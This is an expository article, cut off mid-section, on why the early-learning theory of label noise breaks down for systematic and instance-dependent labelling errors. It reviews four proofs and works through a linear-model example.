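# Why early-learning theory fails for systematic and instance-dependent label errors

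## What is early learning, and what kinds of labelling error are there?

Label noise means wrong labels in a model's training data. It is common because people paid to label photographs make mistakes, and tools that infer a label from the text around a picture also produce wrong labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are wrong.

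Early in training, a neural network tends to predict the true label even for many examples whose given label is wrong. Later, it learns to reproduce the wrong labels. Researchers call the first phase early learning and the second memorization. Proofs and many experiments support this account for labelling errors that occur by chance. The account can fail when annotators share a misconception and therefore make the same mistake on the same kind of input.

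### Labels, loss and gradient descent

In supervised learning, a model receives examples that each pair an input with a label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the example of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In this example, it turns a photograph into a probability for each label. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the given label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the given label. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

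Training uses gradient descent to lower the average loss over all the examples. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the average loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. In practice, a step usually uses a small random batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

The loss is an average over examples, so each training step averages a contribution from every example. For cross-entropy, the size of that contribution depends on the gap between the network's output probabilities and the given label, so an example the network already fits hardly moves the parameters. The formula is the same whether the label is right or wrong. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) points out that a wrong label enters the calculation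 only through this gap, where it reverses the direction of the example's contribution.

A network with more parameters than training examples is overparameterized, and most modern networks are. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, after replacing every training label with a random one. A network with 1,649,402 parameters still fitted all of the training labels, but its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. They also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labelling of n inputs that each consist of d numbers. A network of ordinary size can therefore memorize individual wrong labels, and its capacity alone cannot explain why it would predict the true label for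 a mislabelled example.

### Early learning in a training run

Liu and colleagues give the standard account of how a network learns when only some labels are wrong. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained a ResNet-34, a common 34-layer image-recognition network. They plotted its predictions separately for clean examples (those with the right label) and mislabelled ones. For a mislabelled photograph, the network can predict the true class, the wrong class given by the label, or some third class.

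Early in training, the network correctly classifies a growing share of the mislabelled photographs. It often predicts "frog" for a photograph of a frog labelled "truck", although predicting "truck" would give a lower loss. Later, the share of correct predictions falls and more predictions match the wrong labels, as the network fits those labels one by one using details peculiar to each photograph. Liu and colleagues also prove that a simple linear model goes through the same two phases.

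Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured these phases in a smaller setting. They trained a network with 669,706 parameters on the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set, after giving 40% of the digits a wrong label at random. After 5 epochs, the network predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled images and the given wrong digit for at most 3%. Its predictions matched 59.1% of the training labels, close to the 60% they would match if every digit were identified correctly. Accuracy on new images peaked at 96.5% at about the same time. The network had memorized a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 12, half by epoch 20 and nine tenths by epoch 45. By epoch 200, it had memorized 98% of them, and accuracy on new images had fallen to 65.9%.

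Language models can behave in the same way. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that models trained on additions, some with wrong answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, gave the correct sums for nearly all of the corrupted problems by step 4,000 and began to memorize the wrong answers afterwards. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that fitted the wrong labels sooner than the right ones at the start of training, both on modular arithmetic and on MNIST. Those networks trained on the full data set at every step instead of on small batches, and the proposed explanation is that each mislabelled example can then have a larger influence on training. Early learning is therefore a strong tendency under common training procedures, but it is not guaranteed.

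The idea of early learning came out of the puzzle posed by Zhang and colleagues, of whether networks that can memorize anything also memorize real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, argued that networks do not learn real data by brute-force memorization. In one experiment they trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points. On real data, many images were classified correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time, as one would expect if some images fit a common pattern and others do not. On random data, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. In another experiment they replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones, and accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set. They concluded that networks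 first learn simple patterns, meaning patterns that many examples share.

That conclusion applies to any shared pattern, correct or not. When the wrong labels are random, the true rule is the only pattern the labels share, so a network that learns shared patterns first will learn the true rule first.

The finding also supported an older practice, early stopping, which means ending training before memorization sets in, typically when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving. In the MNIST run above, stopping at the right moment made a difference of about 30 percentage points in accuracy. Researchers now dispute how much large networks need early stopping. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Small and shallow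 networks became less accurate at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars' labels. Larger and deeper ones reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and the same was true when the random labels were on photographs of cats and dogs. It is not yet known why depth and size have this effect.

### A scale of labelling errors

The kinds of labelling error differ in what the chance of a mistake depends on. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) describes this with a flip probability ρ_y(x), the probability that an input x of true class y receives the wrong label. The errors have more structure when this probability depends on more of x and y.

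Suppose that annotators label 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and make about 200 mistakes, a noise rate of 2%. Two hundred of the cats belong to a hairless breed. The mistakes can be distributed across the photographs in very different ways.

| Kind of error | Flip probability | Hairless cats with the label "dog" | Usual label of a hairless cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 2% for every photograph | about 4 of 200 | cat |
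| Class-conditional noise | 4% for every cat, 0 for every dog | about 8 of 200 | cat |
| Instance-dependent noise | 30% for a hairless cat, about 1.4% for any other animal | about 60 of 200 | cat |
| Systematic error | 100% for a hairless cat, 0 for any other animal | 200 of 200 | dog |

With random flips, the probability of a flip is the same for every example. Noise rates from different papers may not be comparable, because some experimenters draw the new label only from the incorrect classes, while others draw it from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, "40% noise" under the second method leaves only about 36% of the labels wrong.

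In class-conditional noise, the probability of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people are more likely to mistake for a cat than for a fish. A table can list these probabilities, with one entry for each pair of true and given labels. Pair-flip noise is an extreme case, in which all mislabelled examples of a class receive the same wrong label.

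With instance-dependent noise, the probability of a label error can vary with the input itself. Menon and colleagues analyse one plausible form, in which errors are more common on inputs that are harder to classify. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses common statistical terms, calling random flips noise "completely at random", class-conditional noise "at random" and instance-dependent noise "not at random". Much of the machine-learning literature treats human error as purely random, but *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that research in other fields has long found it to be structured.

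Systematic error is the extreme case of instance-dependent noise. Annotators follow a rule that is wrong for one kind of input, rather than making occasional mistakes. Call the true rule f\*(x), the correct label of input x, and the rater rule g(x), the label that annotators consistently give it. In the example, f\* and g agree on 9,800 photographs and disagree on 200. Those 200 share the trait that triggers the error, hairlessness.

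Under class-conditional noise, as Baygorrea and Gomes observe, the wrong labels contain no information about the input beyond its true class, so a network can reproduce particular errors only by memorizing them. Under instance-dependent noise, the errors depend on the input itself, so a network that reproduces them may have memorized them or learned the pattern behind them.

### Uneven noise and a locally wrong majority

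A good deal of instance-dependent label noise is fairly harmless. Its effect depends on whether the true label stays in the majority for every kind of input.

For two classes the reason takes one line of algebra. Let η(x) be the probability that the true label of x is "cat", let η̄(x) be the probability that the given label is "cat", and let ρ(x) be the flip probability, the same for both classes. Then

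η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (η(x) − ½).

The best possible classifier answers "cat" wherever the probability of "cat" exceeds ½. As long as ρ(x) is below ½, the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, so both sides of the equation have the same sign and the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the true ones. This holds however much the noise varies between inputs. For example, if annotators mistake 30% of hairless cats for dogs, 70% of the labels on hairless cats are still "cat". At ρ(x) = ½, the labels on that kind of input carry no information. Above ½, the factor is negative, and the best classifier for the noisy labels is wrong about exactly those inputs. Instance-dependent noise can therefore be below or above this threshold. It would be above if annotators called hairless cats dogs 60% of the time, and systematic error is the case furthest above it.

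Label noise still does harm when every flip probability is below 50%. Menon and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess error (its error rate minus the lowest rate any classifier could achieve) is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times as large on true labels as on noisy labels, where ρ_max is the highest flip probability for any input. That factor is 2.5 when ρ_max is 30% and 10 when it is 45%. The result concerns what a flexible enough model can achieve with enough data, and doesn't establish what a network learns first.

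With more than two classes, the true label only has to be more common than any single wrong label, so early learning can work even when most labels are wrong. In one of Baygorrea and Gomes's conditions, 80% of the digit images had a wrong label. The errors were spread over the nine other digits, so within each class, each wrong digit made up about 9% of the labels and the true digit made up 20%. After 5 epochs, the network predicted the true digit for 82.8% of the mislabelled images.

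A network is more likely to learn label errors early when they are concentrated on one wrong class than when they are spread evenly. When Baygorrea and Gomes flipped 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit up, the true label led by only 60 to 40. After one epoch, the network gave the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images, against 0.8% when the same number of errors was spread evenly. Hardly any of this was memorization, since the network had begun to apply the error to correctly labelled images too, making the same mistake on about 19% of all images.

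Whether a wrong label is in the majority also depends on how the inputs are grouped. The 200 hairless cats labelled "dog" make up 4% of all 5,000 cats but 100% of the hairless ones. For a network that cannot detect hairlessness, these labels are scattered exceptions to the rule for cats, much like random flips. If the network can detect hairlessness, the labels follow a consistent rule, in which furry cats are cats and hairless ones are dogs. The problem therefore arises only when some kind of input has a flip probability above one half and the network can recognize that kind by a trait.

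When both are present, knowing that networks learn shared patterns first is no longer enough to predict what they will learn, because the true rule f\* and the rater rule g are both patterns, and g is the one that fits the labels. Does a network predict f\* on the inputs with the trait early in training, or does it learn g from the start? If it learns g, can any method recover f\* from the labels alone? The same questions arise when the labels come from a weaker AI model or from human raters who share a bias.

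## What do the proofs of early learning assume about the errors?

Whether a network first learns f\* or g depends on how the contributions of clean and mislabelled examples add up in each training step. Four published proofs of early learning analyse this sum for different models and kinds of data. In each one, wrong labels cancel part of the contribution of right labels on similar inputs, and the remainder points towards the true rule. The proofs differ in what they assume about the errors to guarantee such a remainder. Below, ρ is the fraction of wrong labels, either in a whole data set or in one group of inputs.

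### Two clouds of points and a linear classifier

The theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns inputs that are lists of p numbers. Inputs of one class have Gaussian scatter around a centre +v and inputs of the other around −v, where v is a vector of length 1. The scatter has the same small standard deviation σ in every direction. Only the position along v carries information about the class. The scatter in the other directions adds up, so a typical input lies about σ√p from its centre, much further than the distance of 2 between the centres.

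The theorem assumes that labels are flipped at random. With probability Δ, a coin toss replaces the true label. Half of the tosses give the correct label anyway, so the fraction of wrong labels is ρ = Δ/2. The theorem holds for any ρ below 50%.

The classifier is linear: it has a weight vector θ and predicts the class from the sign of θ·x. Write each given label as ε = +1 or −1. A step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss then moves θ in the direction

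(1/2n) Σ (εᵢ − tanh(θ·xᵢ)) xᵢ,

where n is the number of examples and tanh squeezes the classifier's current output into the range from −1 to 1. At the start θ is random and these outputs are close to 0, so the first steps follow the average of εᵢxᵢ, each input multiplied by its given label. In the direction of v, a clean example contributes +1 to this average, give or take the scatter, and a mislabelled example contributes −1. The average contribution is

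(1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ.

If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, 800 contributions of +1 and 200 of −1 leave 600 in the direction of the true rule.

Liu and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the step and v is at least 1/6 throughout the first phase. For a random direction in so many dimensions, it would be close to 0. By the end of the phase, the classifier predicts the true label for more than 99.99% of the mislabelled examples, up from about half. The clean examples also fit better by then, and their terms in the sum have shrunk, while the terms of the mislabelled examples have grown. In the long run, the classifier memorizes every wrong label. This last part of the theorem requires p to be larger than (1 − ρ)n, so that there are enough directions perpendicular to v to fit individual examples.

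The proof uses the assumption of random flips twice. First, the average along v is 1 − 2ρ only if mislabelled inputs lie as far along v, on average, as the other inputs of their class. Second, the proof treats the mislabelled examples as a random subset of the training set to conclude that a classifier that is accurate in general is also accurate on them. If the mislabelled inputs all shared a trait unrelated to v, the average along v could still be 1 − 2ρ, but the inputs would no longer be a random subset.

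### Tight clusters with arbitrary errors

The assumption that labels flip independently is strong, and an earlier theorem in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) does not need it. The theorem assumes that inputs fall into K tight clusters of roughly equal size, with every input within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre. All members of a cluster have the same true label, but a class may consist of several clusters, so the classes need not be linearly separable. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the values for any two classes differ by at least δ.

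The proofs' only condition on the errors is that at most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong. An adversary who had seen all the data could choose which labels are wrong and which wrong values they take.

The model is a network with one hidden layer, and gradient descent minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the given labels. The theorem requires sufficiently tight clusters, a sufficiently wide hidden layer and ρ ≤ δ/8. For two classes with labels −1 and +1, δ is 2, so up to 25% of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. Under these conditions, after a limited number of steps, the network's output is closer to the true label than to any other label for every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre, including every mislabelled training example.

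The proof rests on a property of similar inputs: a small change to the parameters alters the network's outputs on them by almost the same amount. Li and colleagues split the gap that training has to close into two parts:

given labels − outputs = (true labels − outputs) + (given labels − true labels).

The first part is nearly constant within a cluster, so gradient descent can remove it quickly, because a step that reduces it for one example reduces it for all of them. The second part is zero for clean examples and large for mislabelled ones, so it varies sharply within a cluster. Its cluster average is the only constant component, and only that component affects the network early in training.

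If 20 of the 100 inputs in a cluster with true label +1 are labeled −1, each of those 20 errors is −2, and the average error over the cluster is −0.4. The network's output on this cluster moves toward 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the average of the given labels, which is still closer to +1 than to −1. In general, the output moves toward 1 − 2ρ, the same quantity as in the linear model.

This calculation also shows that the limit of 25% is conservative, since an output of 1 − 2ρ has the right sign for any ρ below 50%. The limit is lower because the proof shows only that the output ends up within 4ρ of the true label, and it requires 4ρ to be at most half the distance between classes. The limit tightens further when many classes share the scale from −1 to 1. With ten evenly spaced classes, δ is 2/9 and the theorem allows fewer than 3% wrong labels per cluster, far below what networks tolerate in experiments.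 Li and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with half of the labels replaced at random, and with early stopping its predictions matched the true labels of nearly all the training images.

To also memorize the wrong labels, the network must give different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues prove that the parameters must then move a distance of at least order δ/ε₀ from their starting values, which takes many more steps. If the inputs in a cluster are exactly identical, the network never memorizes the wrong labels and early stopping is unnecessary.

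Random flips are therefore sufficient for early learning but not necessary. However, the limit on errors must hold in every cluster separately. If the hairless cats that annotators label as dogs sit in the same tight cluster as other cats, the theorem guarantees that the network will at first classify them as cats, but the theorem does not apply if they form their own cluster.

Researchers disagree about how well real data meet the clustering condition. Li and colleagues computed how the outputs of a network with about 270,000 parameters respond to small parameter changes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars. They found only 10 to 20 patterns of joint response with more than a tenth of the strength of the largest, as would be expected if photographs fell into a few groups whose members' outputs move together. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority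 Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, object that the theorem needs several clean examples at practically the same location as each mislabelled one, and that real data sets often lack them.

### Opposing gradients in a wide network

Their own analysis replaces tight clusters with an assumption about whole classes. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, the gradient of the loss on one example is

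(f(x) − y) · ∇h(x),

where f(x) is the probability the network gives to label 1, y is the given label, and h(x) is the network's output before its conversion into a probability. The factor ∇h(x) is a direction in parameter space that depends on the input alone, and similar inputs have similar directions. For very wide two-layer networks at the start of training, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin prove that the angle between two such directions grows with the angle between the inputs.

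An untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so a mislabelled example pushes the parameters about as hard as a correctly labelled example of the same true class, but in the opposite direction.

The assumption about the errors comes in when these pushes are added up. Under random flips, the mislabelled members of a class have the same distribution of inputs as its clean members, so their average direction ∇h is the same. The two sums then point in exactly opposite directions and differ only in size:

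gradient of mislabelled examples = −α · gradient of clean examples, with α = ρ/(1 − ρ).

With 30% wrong labels, α is about 0.43. As long as α is below 1, the combined step has the same direction as a step on the true labels but is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times as long. At the start of training, this factor is 1 − 2ρ, or 0.4 for 30% wrong labels. Wrong labels therefore slow the network down early in training without changing what it learns.

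As training continues, the loss on the clean examples falls and the loss on the mislabelled ones rises. An example's gradient grows with its misfit, so α increases. When α reaches 1, the clean examples no longer dominate and memorization can begin. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin measured the two gradients on the handwritten digits 7 and 9 with 40% of the labels wrong. The clean gradient was about 1.5 times as large as the mislabelled one at the start, as the formula predicts, and the ratio fell to about 1 by the time accuracy on new digits peaked.

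With C classes, the initial ratio of the clean gradient to the opposing gradient from wrong labels is roughly C − 1 times larger than with two classes. For example, an untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1. A clean example raises the output for its true class with a weight of 0.9, while a mislabelled one lowers that output with a weight of 0.1. At 40% wrong labels, the clean gradient is about 13.5 times as large as the opposing one, compared with 1.5 times for two classes.

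The proof derives the exact opposition of the two gradients only at the start of training and assumes it for later steps, so the result is weaker than it may appear. The argument for this assumption is that ∇h barely changes during training in very wide networks, which keeps each example's gradient pointing along the same line.

### A network whose features change

Li and colleagues also analyse parameters that stay close to their starting values. In this regime, often called lazy training, a network hardly changes the features it computes from its inputs. Practical networks do change their features. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that early learning and memorization occur in a small network that also changes its features.

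The theorem assumes that each input has two patches. One contains the signal, a fixed vector μ for one class and −μ for the other. The second contains a random vector that is specific to the example and unrelated to its class. A true label of +1 flips with probability τ₊ and a true label of −1 with probability τ₋. Both probabilities must be below one half, but they may differ, so the theorem covers class-conditional noise. The network is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters to both patches.

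Han and colleagues split the weights of each filter into a multiple of μ and a multiple of each example's private vector. The change in the signal part at each step is proportional to

Σ (clean examples) |ℓ′| − Σ (mislabelled examples) |ℓ′|,

where |ℓ′| measures how strongly the loss on an example responds to a change in the output. Early in training no example's |ℓ′| is close to zero, so the clean examples prevail through their greater number and the signal part grows. Clean and mislabelled examples alike also strengthen the weights on their own private vectors. But the model has so many dimensions that these vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and no example helps to fit another one's wrong label.

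By the end of the first stage, the signal part is larger than the part for any private vector. The network then predicts the true class for every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and its loss is higher on every mislabelled example than on any clean one. Some remedies exploit this difference in loss. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero and the network memorizes a fixed share of the wrong labels. The error on test inputs is then at least half the smaller of the two flip probabilities. This lower bound applies to test inputs that reuse private vectors from the training set, with some fresh noise added, to imitate misleading backgrounds. It does not apply to entirely new inputs.

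The two stages also appeared when Han and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 airplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. They used an attribution method to estimate which pixels influenced each prediction. Early in training, the influential pixels were mainly on the airplanes' wings and the cars' outlines, and later they were scattered over the background.

The proof requires the label flips to be independent of the private vectors. If a feature in the second patch caused annotators' mistakes, the mislabelled examples would share that feature, so it would not be private. Han and colleagues list input-dependent errors among the limitations of their analysis.

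### What the four proofs have in common

| Data and model | Errors the theorem allows | Step that relies on this |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds, linear classifier | Random flips, ρ below 50% | The average contribution along v is 1 − 2ρ, and the mislabelled examples are a random subset |
| Tight clusters, network with one hidden layer | Any errors, up to a fraction δ/8 of each cluster | The average error in each cluster is small |
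| Two classes, very wide network | Random flips, ρ below 50% | Clean and mislabelled members of a class have the same distribution of inputs |
| Signal patch and private patch, two-layer convolutional network | Flips with a probability below 50% that may depend on the class | Clean examples outnumber mislabelled ones on the signal, and the flips are independent of the private patch |

The factor 1 − 2ρ also determines whether the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is right when data is unlimited. In these proofs it describes the first steps of training, which again depend on the value of ρ within each group of similar inputs. If correct labels are in the majority in every such group, the early steps lead towards the true rule.

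Random flips make this majority easy to guarantee because they give every group about the same ρ, but the guarantee still depends on group size. If 20% of labels flip at random, a group of 200 inputs will almost never have a wrong majority, but a group of five will about 6% of the time. A rare kind of input can therefore end up with mostly wrong labels even when the annotators have no misconception about it.

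Conversely, instance-dependent noise can meet the condition. If annotators mislabel 20% of hairless cats and 1% of other animals, the error rate in every cluster is below the formal limit of 25% set by Li and colleagues. If they mislabel 30% of hairless cats, the error rate in that cluster exceeds the limit, but the cluster's average label still favours the true label.

Systematic error violates the assumptions of all four theorems when the network can distinguish the inputs that trigger it. In a cluster of hairless cats that are all labelled "dog", ρ is 1 and 1 − 2ρ is −1, so the theorems guarantee nothing about these inputs. This doesn't prove that a network will learn the rater rule early, because the proofs give only sufficient conditions and a network might predict the true label for some other reason.

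### Modular arithmetic, where wrong labels can come first

Even when the errors are random, the usual order of learning can be reversed, as it was in the modular addition experiments in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. The experiments use all 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Half of the pairs form the training set, and some of those get a random wrong answer. A two-layer network receives the two numbers as separate symbols, with no information about their order or size, and trains on the whole training set at every step.

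The wrong answers took an early lead with several optimizers (variants of gradient descent), and the lead was wider when fewer answers were wrong. The paper's explanation is that the mislabelled examples are few, so a step that helps them as a group helps each one by a comparatively large amount. Small batches weaken the effect, because a step that helps to memorize one batch's errors does little to help memorize the next batch's.

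*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to the task. Two inputs are similar for this network if they share a number, because the network uses that number's parameters in both calculations. Such inputs never have the same correct answer, as 5 + 8 and 5 + 9 show, so clean examples that share a number cannot reinforce each other by pushing its parameters towards the same answer. Examples with random answers sometimes have the same one, and then they reinforce each other.

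The size of the effect follows from a count. In the full table for a modulus P, each pair shares a number with 2(P − 1) other pairs. A random answer matches the label of any one of them with probability 1/P, so a mislabelled example has on average 2(1 − 1/P) partners that share both a number and a label with it. A clean example has such partners only among the mislabelled examples. If these make up a fraction α of the data, a clean example has on average 2α(1 − 1/P) partners. With P = 113 and 10% wrong answers, that is about 1.98 partners for a mislabelled example and 0.2 for a clean one. The calculation applies to the earliest phase of training, from small starting parameters. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the loss on mislabelled examples did fall faster than the loss on clean examples during that phase at almost every noise level.

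This exception fits the premise of the four proofs fairly well. The proofs assume that similar inputs mostly share a label. In modular addition, the true rule itself prevents this, so there is no majority label among similar inputs for early learning to use.

The paper that reported the effect in modular addition also reported it for handwritten digits, but the evidence there is much weaker. With 5% of the labels wrong, a network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after its first full pass over MNIST. After the second pass, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the right ones. A network that misreads 97% of the images will match some wrong labels by accident. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, it should match about 97/9, or 10.8%, of them, almost exactly the observed figure. The first-pass result is therefore what one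 would expect from a network that had learned nothing about individual wrong labels.

A network can also learn modular addition despite a late start. Wang and colleagues trained networks on data with 10% wrong answers and varied the weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. Without weight decay, the network memorized the training set and got essentially no new sums right. With a moderate amount, it learned both the rule and the wrong answers, and with somewhat more, it learned only the rule. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, even networks trained with 80% wrong answers contained the rule. Their raw outputs on new sums were poor, but became almost perfect when only the strongest periodic component of each hidden unit's weights was kept.

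### When fitting every random label does no harm

A second exception concerns what happens after early learning. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, whose large networks were most accurate after fitting every random label, also found a mathematical model in which this happens. Each training label in the model either follows a shared linear rule or is set by a coin toss. The learner is a kernel method, which measures the similarity of two inputs with a fixed formula and predicts a new label from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs.

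When the inputs have very many dimensions, the similarity formula behaves like the sum of a linear part and an individual part. The linear part relates different inputs to one another and can learn the shared rule. The individual part is in effect each training input's similarity to itself alone, so it can fit one label without changing predictions elsewhere. Let b be the strength of the individual part relative to the linear part. If training runs to the end, the linear part weights each input direction by s/(s + b), where s is the variance of the inputs in that direction. A larger b therefore reduces how much the shared rule changes to fit random labels, much as an explicit penalty on large weights would.

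The value of b determines whether early stopping helps:

- If b is small, the linear part begins to fit the random labels. The error on new inputs falls and then rises, so it is best to stop early.
- If b is large, the error keeps falling until every label fits. The final result is still worse than another kernel could achieve, because the large b restrains the linear part too much.
- At the boundary between these two regimes, training to the end gives the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time, although the learner reproduces every random label.

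In the boundary case, memorization still comes after the learner has begun to pick up the shared rule, but it does not damage that rule. By contrast, Han and colleagues proved that late training harms their shallow, two-layer network, and Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin found that error fell and then rose, as usual, when they trained two common kernels on the digits 7 and 9 with 40% wrong labels. The kernel result does not explain how training gives large networks a similar balance, and it assumes that the random labels are independent of the inputs, so the learner must fit each one separately.

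## What changes in the mathematics when the errors follow a rule?

The four proofs show when early learning must happen, but not what a model learns first when most labels on some recognizable kind of input are wrong. A linear model with two weights is enough to show the possible outcomes, because an exact formula describes its entire training.

### A worked example with one trait

The example is an illustration made for this text. Each input has a true label s, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Independently of s, a fraction q = 0.2 of the inputs have a trait. Let b be 1 if the trait is present and 0 if it is absent. The input is the vector

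x = s·v + κ·b·u,

where v and u are perpendicular directions of length 1 and other noise is negligible. The position along v reveals the true label and the position along u reveals the trait. The number κ is the strength of the trait relative to the class signal.

Raters give the label +1 to every input with the trait and label all other inputs correctly. So the label is wrong only when an input has the trait and its true label is −1, which is the case for 10% of the data. The model is linear with no constant term, so its score is w_v·s + κ·w_u·b, and it predicts the sign of the score.

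| True label s | Trait b | Share of inputs | Given label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 40% | +1 | w_v |
| −1 | 0 | 40% | −1 | −w_v |
| +1 | 1 | 10% | +1 | w_v + κw_u |
| −1 | 1 | 10% | +1 (wrong) | −w_v + κw_u |

Both weights start at zero. Training minimizes half the expected squared difference between the score and the given label, using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The expectation covers unlimited data, so the model can only learn patterns and cannot memorize individual examples.

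Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to the average of (given label − score) times the matching coordinate of the input. Because s averages to zero and is independent of b, the two weights do not affect each other:

dw_v/dt = (1 − q) − w_v

dw_u/dt = κq − κ²q·w_u

The 1 − q in the first line is the average of s times the given label. This product is 1 for every input without the trait and averages to zero over those with it. The κq in the second line is the average of κb times the given label, which is always +1 when b is 1. The solutions are

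w_v(t) = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−t))

κ·w_u(t) = 1 − e^(−κ²qt).

On the mislabelled inputs, the score −w_v + κw_u starts at zero, and a negative score means a correct prediction. Learning the true rule lowers the score at an initial rate of 0.8, while learning the rater rule raises it at an initial rate of 0.2κ².

| Trait strength κ | Speed of the trait, κ²q | Prediction on the mislabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|
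| 1 | 0.2 | true label until t ≈ 8.04, then the raters' label |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | true label until t ≈ 3.26, then the raters' label |
| 2 | 0.8 | raters' label from the start |
| 4 | 3.2 | raters' label from the start |

With κ = 1, early learning works and early stopping still helps. The weight w_v reaches half its final value at t ≈ 0.7, leaving a long period when the model is right about every input before the switch at about t = 5 ln 5 ≈ 8.05. This estimate is slightly later than the exact value because the formula treats w_v as already at its final value. With κ of 2 or more, there is no such period, and no stopping time gives the true label.

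For any q, the model reproduces the error from the start if κ² is at least (1 − q)/q. A rare trait must therefore be strong to have this effect. If only 2% of inputs have it, κ must be at least 7. With κ = 1, the model would predict the true label for the mislabelled inputs until t ≈ 196.

Suppose instead that 10% of the labels are flipped at random. The average of s times the given label is again 0.8, so w_v follows the same curve as before. But the labels on inputs with the trait now average to zero, so w_u stays at zero and the model predicts the true label for every input throughout training. The two data sets have the same number of wrong labels and the same effect on w_v, and differ only in whether the errors add up along u.

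### Errors that the trait triggers only sometimes

Suppose that the raters make their mistake on only 40% of the inputs where they could make it, and that κ is 4. Just 4% of all labels are then wrong. The score on an input with the trait and true label −1 becomes

−0.92(1 − e^(−t)) + 0.4(1 − e^(−3.2t)).

This is positive until about t = 0.34 and negative afterwards, ending at −0.52. The model is wrong at first and right later, so stopping too early leaves it wrong. This is the reverse of the usual order in early learning, even though the true label is in the majority for every combination of s and b.

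This happens because inputs with the trait are similar even when their true labels differ. The inner product of two inputs is ss′ + κ²bb′. With κ = 4, two inputs with the trait have an inner product of 17 if their true labels match and 15 if they are opposite. Early in training, the model hardly separates these cases and treats all inputs with the trait as one group whose labels average +0.4. A correct majority protects early learning only if it holds within the groups that the model separates early. A correct majority within finer groups takes effect later.

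Statistical theory can cover this kind of noise without showing whether a model learns the correct labels first. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows flip probabilities that depend on the input, as long as the probabilities for the two classes sum to less than 1 at every input. In the 40% variant, the sum is 0.4 for inputs with the trait, so the condition holds, but the linear model still starts out wrong. If the trait always triggers the error, the sum is 1 and the condition fails. Every input with the trait is then labeled +1, so the given label carries no information about the true one.

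A different rater rule does not affect the order. Suppose the raters reverse the label of every input with the trait, in both directions. Twice as many labels are wrong as in the first example, but the labels on inputs with the trait average to zero, so w_u stays at zero. The other weight follows w_v = 0.6(1 − e^(−t)), and the model predicts the true label throughout, however strong the trait. A model would have to compute the product of s and b to reproduce this error, and a linear model cannot do that. Whether an error can be learned therefore depends on the model as well as the labels.

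### Fast and slow components of the error

The calculation also applies to any kernel method trained on squared error, and to very wide networks in the lazy regime, which behave like kernel methods. For such a network, the similarity between two inputs is given by the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the gradients ∇h at those inputs, taken with respect to the parameters.

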